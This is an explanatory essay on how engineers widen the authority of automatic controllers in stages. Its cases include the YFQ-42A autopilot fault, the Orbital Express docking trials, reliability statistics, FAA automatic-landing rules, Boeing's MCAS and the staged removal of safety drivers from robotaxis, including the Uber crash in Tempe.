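- An older autopilot can handle take-off and landing, with the new one taking over at height. According to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the autopilot that failed was a new high-performance design, developed for this prototype. But engineers would have to adapt an older autopilot to the new jet, and the adapted version would start with no record of its own.
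- The new autopilot can fly on another aircraft first. General Atomics already uses its MQ-20 Avenger jet as a stand-in when it tests mission software. This would exercise the autopilot's program, but not the weight and balance data for the new aircraft.
- Ground staff can weigh the aircraft and block the take-off if the result differs from the autopilot's figure by more than a few per cent. This is cheap, but it misses an error that develops after the wheels start to roll.

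Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One (2026) that the response to the crash validated a policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. The policy makes sense for an aircraft with nobody aboard, flying over desert. The pause lasted only about six weeks, and a rival design, Anduril's YFQ-44A, kept flying during it. But one crash and a software correction do not validate the policy. The loss was justified only if the team could not have found the error without a crash, and simulation and ground checks can often expose wrong weight and balance figures.

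Other makers also rely on automation from the first flight. Losey (2025), in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*, reports that the YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first test. Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A made its first flight with no human control from taxi to landing, according to Defense Daily's *Talon Blue Debuts In Autonomous Flight From Mojave*.

The YFQ-42A has taken on harder tasks one by one. Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances* reports that it won a first production contract in June 2026 and has flown in formation with crewed F-35 and F-15E fighters. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes its first missile launch from an internal weapons bay. It fired a real missile at a digital target, so the team could test the launch without putting a second aircraft in front of it.

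### Orbital Express

Engineers can introduce automatic control in stages with no person aboard if they find something else to increase gradually. On the Orbital Express mission of 2007, they gradually increased the distance between two spacecraft. DARPA wanted to show that one spacecraft could find, dock with and service another automatically. The servicing craft was ASTRO, and its partner, NEXTSat, could control which way it pointed but could not manoeuvre.

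ASTRO and NEXTSat went into orbit joined together on 8 March and transferred fuel and spare parts before they first separated. *Orbital Express Advanced Video Guidance Sensor*, by Howard, Heaton and colleagues, describes how ASTRO's robotic arm then held NEXTSat and moved it through a series of positions to test the docking sensors, first to the edges of their expected range and then beyond. The arm would still be holding NEXTSat if a sensor lost its target.

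In May the spacecraft separated for the first time. They moved just over 10 metres apart, stayed there for an hour and a half, and docked again. In the second exercise they moved 30 metres apart. On the way back, at 10 metres, an anomaly led to an abort and ASTRO moved away. Backing off is the natural fallback when the danger is a collision, but at 54 metres the two craft no longer faced each other closely enough, and the laser sensor that guided the docking lost its target. The two craft spent eight days between 1 and 6 km apart, far outside the distances the team had practised.

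To bring the two spacecraft together again, the team had to attempt a longer approach than any they had tried. The sensor found its target at 150 metres, although the team had planned to use it only within 120 metres and had tested it on the ground only up to 100. It then guided the automatic approach and docking. The extra range was fortunate, but a team planning such a sequence needs to test the return from where an abort will leave the spacecraft, as well as from the planned distance.

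After the recovery, the team resumed and extended the exercises. *Orbital Express Program Summary* (Leinz, 2012) lists six in all, over distances from 12 metres to more than 400 km. They included approaches by day and night, and one in which ASTRO's arm caught NEXTSat as it floated free. The fuel and parts transfers ran at varying levels of autonomy.

The greater distances also exposed a software fault that the short exercises could not have shown. Beyond about 70 metres, the sensor's image could contain so many stray points of light that its computer could not process them in time, and it sent out bad data. Engineers wrote a correction and tested it on the ground, but decided not to send it to the spacecraft because the sensor worked properly at the close distances where docking depended on it.

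## Deciding when to widen authority

At the end of each stage, engineers decide whether to widen the controller's authority, leave it alone or take some of it back. They can draw on three kinds of evidence. Suppose the water tank's controller has run for 30 days with its heater capped at 1.5 kilowatts and an alarm set at 70 °C:

| Evidence | What engineers look at | The tank after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
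| Understanding | Whether results matched predictions | Cold water warmed by 11 to 12 degrees in the first hour, as calculated |
| Margin | How near the plant came to its limits | The highest reading was 63 °C |
| Track record | How many trials passed without a failure | 30 days, no alarms |

A system can come close to its limit without triggering an alarm. If the water had reached 69.5 °C one afternoon, the record would still show 30 days without an alarm, but nobody should raise the cap. The record is also evidence only about the conditions it covers. To predict what will happen at 3 kilowatts, the engineers need a model of the tank that has already made correct predictions at 1.5 kilowatts.

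### What a run of clean trials supports

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of its trials, and the trials are independent, so one result does not affect the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a run of 299 clean trials has a chance of just under 5%. A team that sees such a run can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For any confidence C, the number of clean trials it needs is

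n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Result | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 trials, no failures | 9.5% |
| 100 trials, no failures | 3% |
| 299 trials, no failures | 1% |
| 473 trials, one failure | 1% |
| 2,995 trials, no failures | 0.1% |

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials give a limit of about 1%. A controller with a failure rate of 1% or more would complete 300 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a particular controller with a clean record has a 95% chance of being good enough.

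If a team plans 299 trials and sees one failure, it needs 473 in all, provided it leaves the controller unchanged. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new controller and must start the count again from zero.

### Why testing cannot prove very high reliability

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. According to RAND, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on US roads in 2013. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains that a driverless fleet would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour (Strigini, 2021).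 If the software were updated during those years, the earlier miles might no longer count.

The problem is worse in aviation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that nobody could demonstrate the reliability required of some critical software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the earlier paper was prompted by requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule above, demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

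Clean operation is also weak evidence about a much longer future. An engineer who starts with no view, and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, would after 100 clean trials give the controller only a 101 in 201 chance of completing the next 100 without a failure. To be more confident, the engineer needs reasons from outside the trials, such as a simple design or a proof about the code.

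Western aviation authorities ask for evidence that software makers followed good practice, but not for statistical proof that the software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing. But it usually applies these requirements to systems that don't need extreme reliability on their own, because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection.

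### Using early operation to justify more

A team that cannot prove a system will be safe for its whole lifetime may still be able to justify running it for the next few months. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a method for calculating how much further operation a record of safe operation supports.

The calculation starts with P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. Engineers judge P before first use, based on how they designed and checked the system. They assume nothing about the kind of fault it might otherwise have, so the method takes the worst case. This is a fault of intermediate frequency, because a frequent one would probably have appeared already and a very rare one will probably stay hidden.

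Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have got through its past operation without a mishap. If the team now plans k times as much operation again, the chance of no mishap is

[P + (1 − P)·s^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)·s],

and the conservative answer is the lowest value this takes for any s between 0 and 1.

Suppose P is 90%, the system has run for 100 days without a mishap, and the team wants to run it for 500 more, so k is 5. The worst case is s = 0.69, which corresponds to a fault that causes a mishap about once in 270 days. The 100 days without a mishap reduce the probability of such a fault from 10% to about 7%. If the fault exists, it has an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next 500 days. The risk of a mishap in that period is therefore about 6%, and the confidence is 94%.

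Bishop and colleagues calculate the P that a team needs for a given confidence:

| Planned operation, compared with past | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The top row shows the benefit of short stages. A team that is only 82% sure of its system can reach 95% confidence in it for another period as long as the last. In the bottom row, past operation adds almost nothing to the team's confidence, so the team must start out nearly as confident as it wants to end up.

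A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. In one example, five vehicles for a mine or a factory run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With P at 92%, that supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence. Five vehicles would take ten years to use up that allowance, but a fleet that grows by ten vehicles a month would do so in about ten months. If the owner adds only three a month for the first year and then ten, the allowance always covers at least 15.4 months of operation, which leaves more time to notice trouble and slow down.

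### What the method assumes

P is the hardest number to defend, and if it is too high, the people near the vehicles bear the extra risk. According to Bishop and colleagues, the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket. Both were expensive systems that their makers had checked at length. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as further cases in which a safety assessment before use may be badly wrong.

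A 90% chance of no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple runtime monitor that brakes for fixed obstacles in a mine, but not for a car that uses machine learning to handle city traffic. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues suggest starting from the probability that the failure rate is below some very low figure. This approach works at first but becomes too pessimistic as the mileage grows.

The method also requires that the system and its surroundings stay the same, and that the record contain no mishaps. A single mishap disproves the claim that the system has no dangerous fault, and removes the confidence based on that claim. That loss of confidence would be justified if a system that should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres had one in its first 100,000.

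How much confidence a team can draw from clean trials depends on whether the trials are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares the usual calculation, which assumes independence, with a cautious one that allows results to depend on each other. The two agree at first. As clean trials accumulate, confidence under the usual calculation approaches certainty, while confidence under the cautious one rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the system is good, but it may also mean that the trials keep repeating the same easy case. A team can reduce this doubt by varying the trials instead of only running more.

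### Sizing the next stage

For failures that do limited harm, a team can plan stages without estimating P. It sets a budget B, the expected number of failures it will accept in the next stage, and takes the upper limit on the failure rate from the trials so far. The next stage then has at most

m = B / upper limit

trials. After 299 clean trials the upper limit is 1%, which gives:

| What a failure would do | Budget | Next stage |
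|---|---|---|
| Leave the water a few degrees too warm | 3 failures | 300 trials |
| Stop production for an hour | 1 failure | 100 trials |
| Damage a pump | 0.1 failures | 10 trials |
| Seriously injure someone | 0.001 failures | None |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that tight limits can speed up a staged plan, because milder failures justify a larger budget and a longer stage. Where a failure could injure someone, a clean record of this length doesn't justify any further trials, and the team has to rely on other evidence.

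With a budget of one failure, if all 100 trials succeed, the team has 399 clean trials, the upper limit falls to 0.75%, and the next stage can have 133 trials. If one of the 100 fails and the team leaves the controller unchanged, the limit rises to about 1.2% and the next stage shrinks to 84. With no failures, going from 299 trials to 2,995 takes about eight stages.

This rule is much stricter than the method of Bishop and colleagues. It allows only five more trials after 299 if the team accepts a 5% chance of a mishap, or roughly 0.05 expected failures. Under Bishop's method, a team that can justify a P of 92% could run about 1,500 trials at the same risk. The difference comes entirely from what the engineers claim to have known before the first trial, so an outside reviewer should examine that claim at least as closely as the trial results.

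The rule applies only to further trials of the same kind. If the next stage also adds winter weather, the 1% limit does not apply to the winter trials. A sensible team therefore runs the controller more often or moves it into harder conditions, but not both in one step.

### An algorithm that widens its own limits

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses measurements of the settings already tried to decide which untried settings are safe to test. In a simplified version for the tank, the engineer scores each controller setting by how well it holds the temperature, and any score above 5 is safe. The engineer also assumes that the score changes by at most one point when the gain changes by 50 watts per degree.

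If the safety threshold is 5 and the score can fall by at most one point for every 50 units of change in gain, then a gain of 300 that scores 8 shows that every gain within 150 of it must be safe. The algorithm can now test 450. If that scores 7, the safe range extends to 550. If 550 scores 5.5, the range extends only to 575, because the steps shrink as the margin above the threshold does.

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use SafeOpt to tune a controller. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, predicts the score of each untried setting with a range of uncertainty. The algorithm treats a setting as safe if even the low end of its range is above the threshold. It then tests safe settings that might be the best or might show that more settings are safe, starting with the most uncertain.

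In the experiment, SafeOpt adjusted the control settings of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, in flight. It began with a controller that performed poorly but safely and improved the settings without human intervention. Berkenkamp and colleagues report that the process was fast and safe.

The guarantee holds with high probability, and only if performance changes as smoothly as the model assumes. The abrupt oscillations of fighters whose control surfaces reached their rate limits would break that assumption. The score also has to include everything that matters. A setting that holds a quadrotor steady but overheats its motors would look safe if the score left out motor temperature.

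### Automatic landing in fog

The FAA's criteria for automatic landing combine all three kinds of evidence. They permit it in steadily worse visibility, and the FAA's *AC 120-28A* (1971) already described a "gradual, conservative reduction" of the visibility limits. A 1999 successor, AC 120-28D, covered both the aircraft and the airline. The FAA has since replaced it with two documents, *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations for Takeoff, Landing, and Rollout* (2018) for airlines and *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* (2026) for aircraft makers. Both are guidance, and a company may propose another way to meet the law.

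The aircraft maker has to show that, in normal operation, the probability of each of these errors is at most one in a million:

- touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway
- touching down more than 2,700 feet past it
- putting the outer wheels more than 70 feet from the centreline of a runway 150 feet wide.

Showing from landings alone that an automatic landing system has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of crossing a given touchdown limit would take about 3 million landings without crossing that limit. Makers instead measure how far landings stay from the limits and use a simulation that they have checked against flight tests. Suppose the limits are 200 and 2,700 feet along the runway, and the aircraft touches down on average at 1,450 feet, midway between them. If the touchdown points follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each limit must be at least 4.75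 standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation can then be no more than 1,250 / 4.75, or about 263 feet, which a maker can estimate from far fewer landings. However, gusts or a heavy aircraft may cause more extreme landings than the normal distribution predicts, so the simulation has to vary wind, weight, speed and runway slope over the ranges expected in service.

The FAA also limits how far makers can use simulation to extend the results of test flights, and it allows less extension as conditions become more demanding. An automatic landing system can behave differently at high airports, where the air is thinner. With 10 to 15 test landings at an airport 1,000 feet above sea level, plus simulation, a maker can claim airports up to 6,000 feet. Tests at 5,000 feet support a claim of 8,000, and tests at 9,000 support 10,000. If the tests are at 11,000 feet or above, the maker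 cannot claim any airport higher than the test airport, even with simulation.

The airline then has to show that its own crews, maintenance and procedures work. If it has never flown in the lower categories of visibility, the usual steps are:

| Step | Visibility along the runway | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Ordinary instrument-landing weather | 100 landings with the system, at least 90% successful, with an FAA inspector observing at least 10% of the required number |
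| First validation phase | 1,200 feet or more | Six months of operation |
| Second validation phase | 600 feet or more (700 for some older approvals) | Six months of operation |
| Lowest approved limit | 400 feet, or 300 if automatic steering on the runway survives a failure | Normal service |

Ten failures in 100 landings is a weak track record. At 95% confidence, the airline can claim only that its failure rate is below about 16%. But a failure here may just mean that the system disconnected or the pilots abandoned the approach, and they can see well enough in this weather to land by hand. The aircraft's approval is the main assurance that the landing itself is safe, while the 100 landings mostly reveal problems in how the airline uses the system. The airline records the cause of each failure because a radio signal disturbed by a taxiing aircraft needs a different fix from a faulty autopilot.

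Approval also depends on recent evidence. For the first year, the airline sends the FAA monthly figures on successful and unsuccessful approaches. An aircraft normally loses its clearance for the lowest visibility if 30 days pass without a satisfactory use of the system or a ground check. The FAA can extend that interval if the airline's reliability data justify it.

### Counting the wrong experience

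Teams often count trials from before a software change. Suppose a controller has 299 clean trials, but the engineers changed its software after the first 249. All 299 trials would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, but the new version has only 50, which support a limit of 5.8%. If the change was small, the true rate is probably much lower than 5.8%, but the engineers have to argue that from their knowledge of the change, not from the trial count.

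Testing only in easy conditions causes a similar mistake. Suppose the controller fails in one winter trial out of 20 and never in other seasons, but all 299 trials took place in summer. If winter makes up a quarter of a year's trials, the failure rate over the year is 1.25%, above the limit the team thought it had proved.

The FAA's landing rules guard against the first of these mistakes. If an airline already approved for the middle category of visibility installs new flight control equipment, only landings with the new equipment count, and the airline must make them in ordinary instrument-landing weather. Because of its earlier experience, it needs 50 landings instead of 100.

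Researchers have tried to calculate how much evidence from old conditions should count in new ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an automated vehicle moves to an area where difficult situations make up 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. Confidence in the vehicle starts at 80% and, with no earlier record, rises to 84.4% after 200 clean scenarios in the new area. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raises it only to about 89.9%, where it levels off. The old evidence therefore adds some confidence, even under cautious assumptions, but no amount of it can replace trials in the new conditions. Counting it also depends on an argument that the new area is no harder than the old one, so the method would not apply to a controller going from summer into winter.

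### MCAS

Boeing's 737 MAX is a cautionary example of engineers widening a controller's authority without repeating the analysis behind the old limit. MCAS was software that pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface on the tail. At first it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6° at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° so that MCAS could also work at lower speeds, where each degree has less effect.

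The larger limit changed how much depended on the pilots. Suppose a false sensor reading sets off MCAS, and the stabiliser moves at about a quarter of a degree per second:

| Pilot responds after | Movement with the 0.6° limit | Movement with the 2.5° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, it hardly mattered whether a pilot took four seconds or ten to respond, but under the new one, the slower pilot had two and a half times as much movement to correct as the faster one. Because MCAS could act again after a pilot's correction, two uncorrected activations could total 5° instead of 1.2°.

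Boeing had evidence that pilots might take longer to react than it assumed. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, an employee who had taken part in early simulator trials said the problem needed more analysis. A failure that takes pilots at least ten seconds to counter can be classified as "catastrophic", which requires special safeguards. Boeing decided that pilots would respond within four seconds, which helped it classify the failure as "major", a much milder category. It did not tell the FAA about the early trials or rerun its safety assessments on the updated MCAS logic.

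Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, killing 346 people. The FAA (2022) lists MCAS's trim authority as one of several safety issues in its review of the aircraft, alongside the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated commands and the assumed pilot response. The higher limit was therefore not the only cause, but a new analysis of it would have had to examine the other three issues as well, since it was no longer accurate to assume one small movement and a quick response.

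Before raising a limit, engineers should list every analysis that used the old value and redo each one, rechecking the assumed reaction times and the combined effect of repeated commands. Boeing eventually did this work for MCAS. According to FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the reviewers accepted a new safety assessment dated 25 August 2020. They also asked Boeing to explain an error in its analysis of another failure, a stabiliser runaway at low altitude.

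## Removing the safety driver from road vehicles, and putting one back

Driverless cars provide the fullest public record of a new controller gaining and losing authority, because companies test them on public roads and have to report crashes to regulators. The companies began with a trained safety driver at the wheel, ready to take over. They have since removed the driver from thousands of vehicles and, in some cases, had to put one back.

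### From a driver at the wheel to an empty car

| Stage | Who supervises | What that person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | A trained employee in the driver's seat | Steer or brake at once |
| Observer | An employee aboard who does not drive | Report problems and, in some vehicles, stop the vehicle |
| Remote help | Staff in a control centre, with passengers but no employee aboard | Advise the vehicle or tell it to stop |
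| No one aboard | The same remote staff | The same |

Remote help continues after the last employee has left the car. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new goal while the car does the driving. A slow connection therefore matters less with a remote assistant. If the car cannot continue, it falls back to a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop.

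Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. It still uses drivers when it starts in a new place. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a plan to map the streets and test with specialist drivers first. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which draws on TechCrunch, reports that the service operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024.

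Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor, and began removing these monitors in January 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the distance its cars had driven without supervision rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September. *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (UA.News, 2026) puts the figure at nearly 2 million by the end of September. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has a safety driver in every car.

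Aurora, a truck operator, started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, it put an observer in the driver's seat who did not drive. Its second-generation trucks, launched in July 2026, can run without an observer, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), but PACCAR and Volvo had not yet approved this for their own trucks. Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads* reports that Aurora had passed 500,000 driverless miles by October. Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 of those miles before the new trucks launched, so most of them probably had a person in the cab.

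### Widening one condition at a time

Companies widen a car's operating envelope along several dimensions, usually at different times:

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Area | Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week in October 2026 |
| Speed and type of road | Waymo added California freeways in November 2025; Tesla mostly keeps to slower roads |
| Hours | Tesla's driverless cars in Dallas have run around the clock since 11 November 2026 |
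| Passengers | Waymo first admitted teenagers travelling without an adult in Phoenix in 2025, and in eight cities by December 2026 |
| Vehicle | Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September 2026 and in Dallas in November |

The area figure comes from *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026), and the Dallas hours come from *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (Teslarati, 2026). A company can also control how many people ride within an approved area. In September 2026 Waymo was gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa from a list of tens of thousands (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Admitting teenagers changes what happens after a breakdown, because the only person in the car may be 13, but it does not change the driving.

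Moving onto freeways is a large step. A car needs about 4.7 times as much road to stop at 65 miles an hour as at 30, and a sudden stop in a traffic lane, which is a tolerable fallback on a quiet street, is much more dangerous on a freeway.

Restricting a driverless car to certain weather is harder than restricting it to a certain area, because a map cannot show where the next flood will be. The car or its remote staff have to recognise the water. In May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo vehicle off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its vehicles. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo considered the problem fixed by October.

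### California's permits

California requires a permit for each of three stages: testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operating outside a test programme. A company cannot charge the public for rides during testing. To charge for them afterwards, it also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV adopted revised rules on 28 April 2026. They set these minimum distances on public roads:

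| Before a company may | Cars | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Test without a driver | 50,000 miles with a driver | 500,000 miles with a driver |
| Deploy driverless vehicles | A further 50,000 miles without a driver | A further 500,000 miles without a driver |
| Widen the approved conditions | 25,000 miles | 250,000 miles |

Vehicles limited to 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles at each step. Truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each step in other states, if they file the reports that California requires. Before the first step, the manufacturer has to test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads.

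California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get approval before it adds an area, a type of road, operating hours or a vehicle model, removes a restriction such as one on bad weather, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The list sensibly treats area, speed and weather as separate decisions. It does not include software updates, so a company could drive its 50,000 miles with one version and carry passengers with another. The company does have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

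The law firm Sidley says in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that California will be the only state with fixed mileage requirements, and notes the statistical objection to them. The threshold for cars is 50,000 miles, and the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths is 5,500 times that. Driving 50,000 miles without a failure supports only a claim of less than one failure per 17,000 miles. Testing to the threshold can therefore reveal frequent faults but provides almost no evidence about the risk of deaths.

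More useful evidence may come from the new monthly reports. During tests with a driver, a company must report each time the driver took over because of a system failure. It must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. Braking counts as hard if the vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate of more than 5 metres per second squared, for half a second or longer. These events are much more common than injuries, so a worsening trend will show up sooner.

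The rules took effect in stages and are now in force. Some applied at once, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency-response provisions followed on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and police have been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars since the same date. The monthly reporting duties were to start 120 days after the rules took effect, or about 26 August if counted from the day of adoption. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the first truck-testing permits went to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

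### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with one safety driver aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its findings in 2019, reconstructed the last seconds:

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
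| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised an emergency but suppressed hard braking for one second |
| About 1 second | The driver looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alarm and began to slow |

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking, and relied on the driver to act in the meantime. At 43 miles an hour, the car covered about 23 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 15 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigators, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of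 20 variations.

The driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports the second finding. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate needs about 55 metres to stop. The car would cover that distance in 2.9 seconds, and the system had detected the pedestrian almost twice that long before the crash.

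The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings, so Uber had little evidence that the human fallback it depended on was working. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors.

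### Why supervision gets harder as the car improves

A better automatic driver gives the safety driver less to do. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles and the safety driver misses 2% of these cases. One failure then goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles. If engineers improve the car so that it needs rescuing only once every 10,000 miles, but the safety driver now misses 20% of cases, the rate of uncorrected failures stays the same. The figures are illustrative, but experiments show that people pay less attention the longer they watch and the less often they need to act.

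In Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their detection rate fell within the first half hour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching a picture is a different task from watching a road, but rare failures create the same expectation that nothing is there.

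Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. An obstacle then appeared that the car would not avoid, and 21 of them hit it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but many expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

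In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control when they had only been monitoring and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Some took more than 20 seconds. These takeovers were not urgent, and drivers respond faster in emergencies, so the times are too long to apply there. In *"Take over!"*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), drivers reacted sooner with five seconds' warning of an obstacle than with seven, but they handled the car worse.

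### What helps a safety driver

Good evidence supports shorter shifts, because attention declines within an hour or less. A company can rotate people between driving and other work so nobody watches a quiet road for a whole day. California limits the working hours of test drivers of heavy trucks, but its qualification and training rules set no shift length for people who test cars.

A second person can watch the computer's display and keep the log, so the driver doesn't have to look down. If each person independently misses 20% of problems, the pair misses 4%. Real pairs do less well, because they talk to each other, get tired at the same time and may each assume the other is watching. When Uber resumed automated testing in December 2018, it used two people per car again.

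Cameras can detect a driver who is looking at a phone and sound an alarm at once. This would probably have helped in Tempe, where the driver was distracted for much of the trip. But the test-track experiment shows that cameras miss a driver who is looking at the hazard and still expects the car to handle it.

Planted test events address that expectation more directly. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images, which makes targets less rare and measures how many the staff miss. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced misses with short bursts of frequent targets and immediate feedback. Companies can do the same with safety drivers on a closed track by staging failures without warning. On public roads the test has to be harmless, such as a light the driver must acknowledge. Such a test checks alertness but not the ability to judge traffic. There is much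 less evidence for planted events in driving than in baggage screening.

Training should also match the car's maturity. California requires this in the training of test drivers, along with practice in recovering from hazards. An early prototype makes frequent mistakes that keep its driver busy, while the driver of a nearly finished car must stay ready to take over even after months without having to.

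### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo has published more about its safety without a driver than its competitors have. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers all its driving with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from its federal reports and estimated human crash rates from police records in the same cities. They adjusted the human rates for the streets where Waymo drives most and, for less severe injuries, for crashes that nobody reports to the police. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

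Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths. The last figure is the least certain because it is based on very few crashes. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has more recently claimed reductions of 95% for serious crashes and 82% for crashes with injuries.

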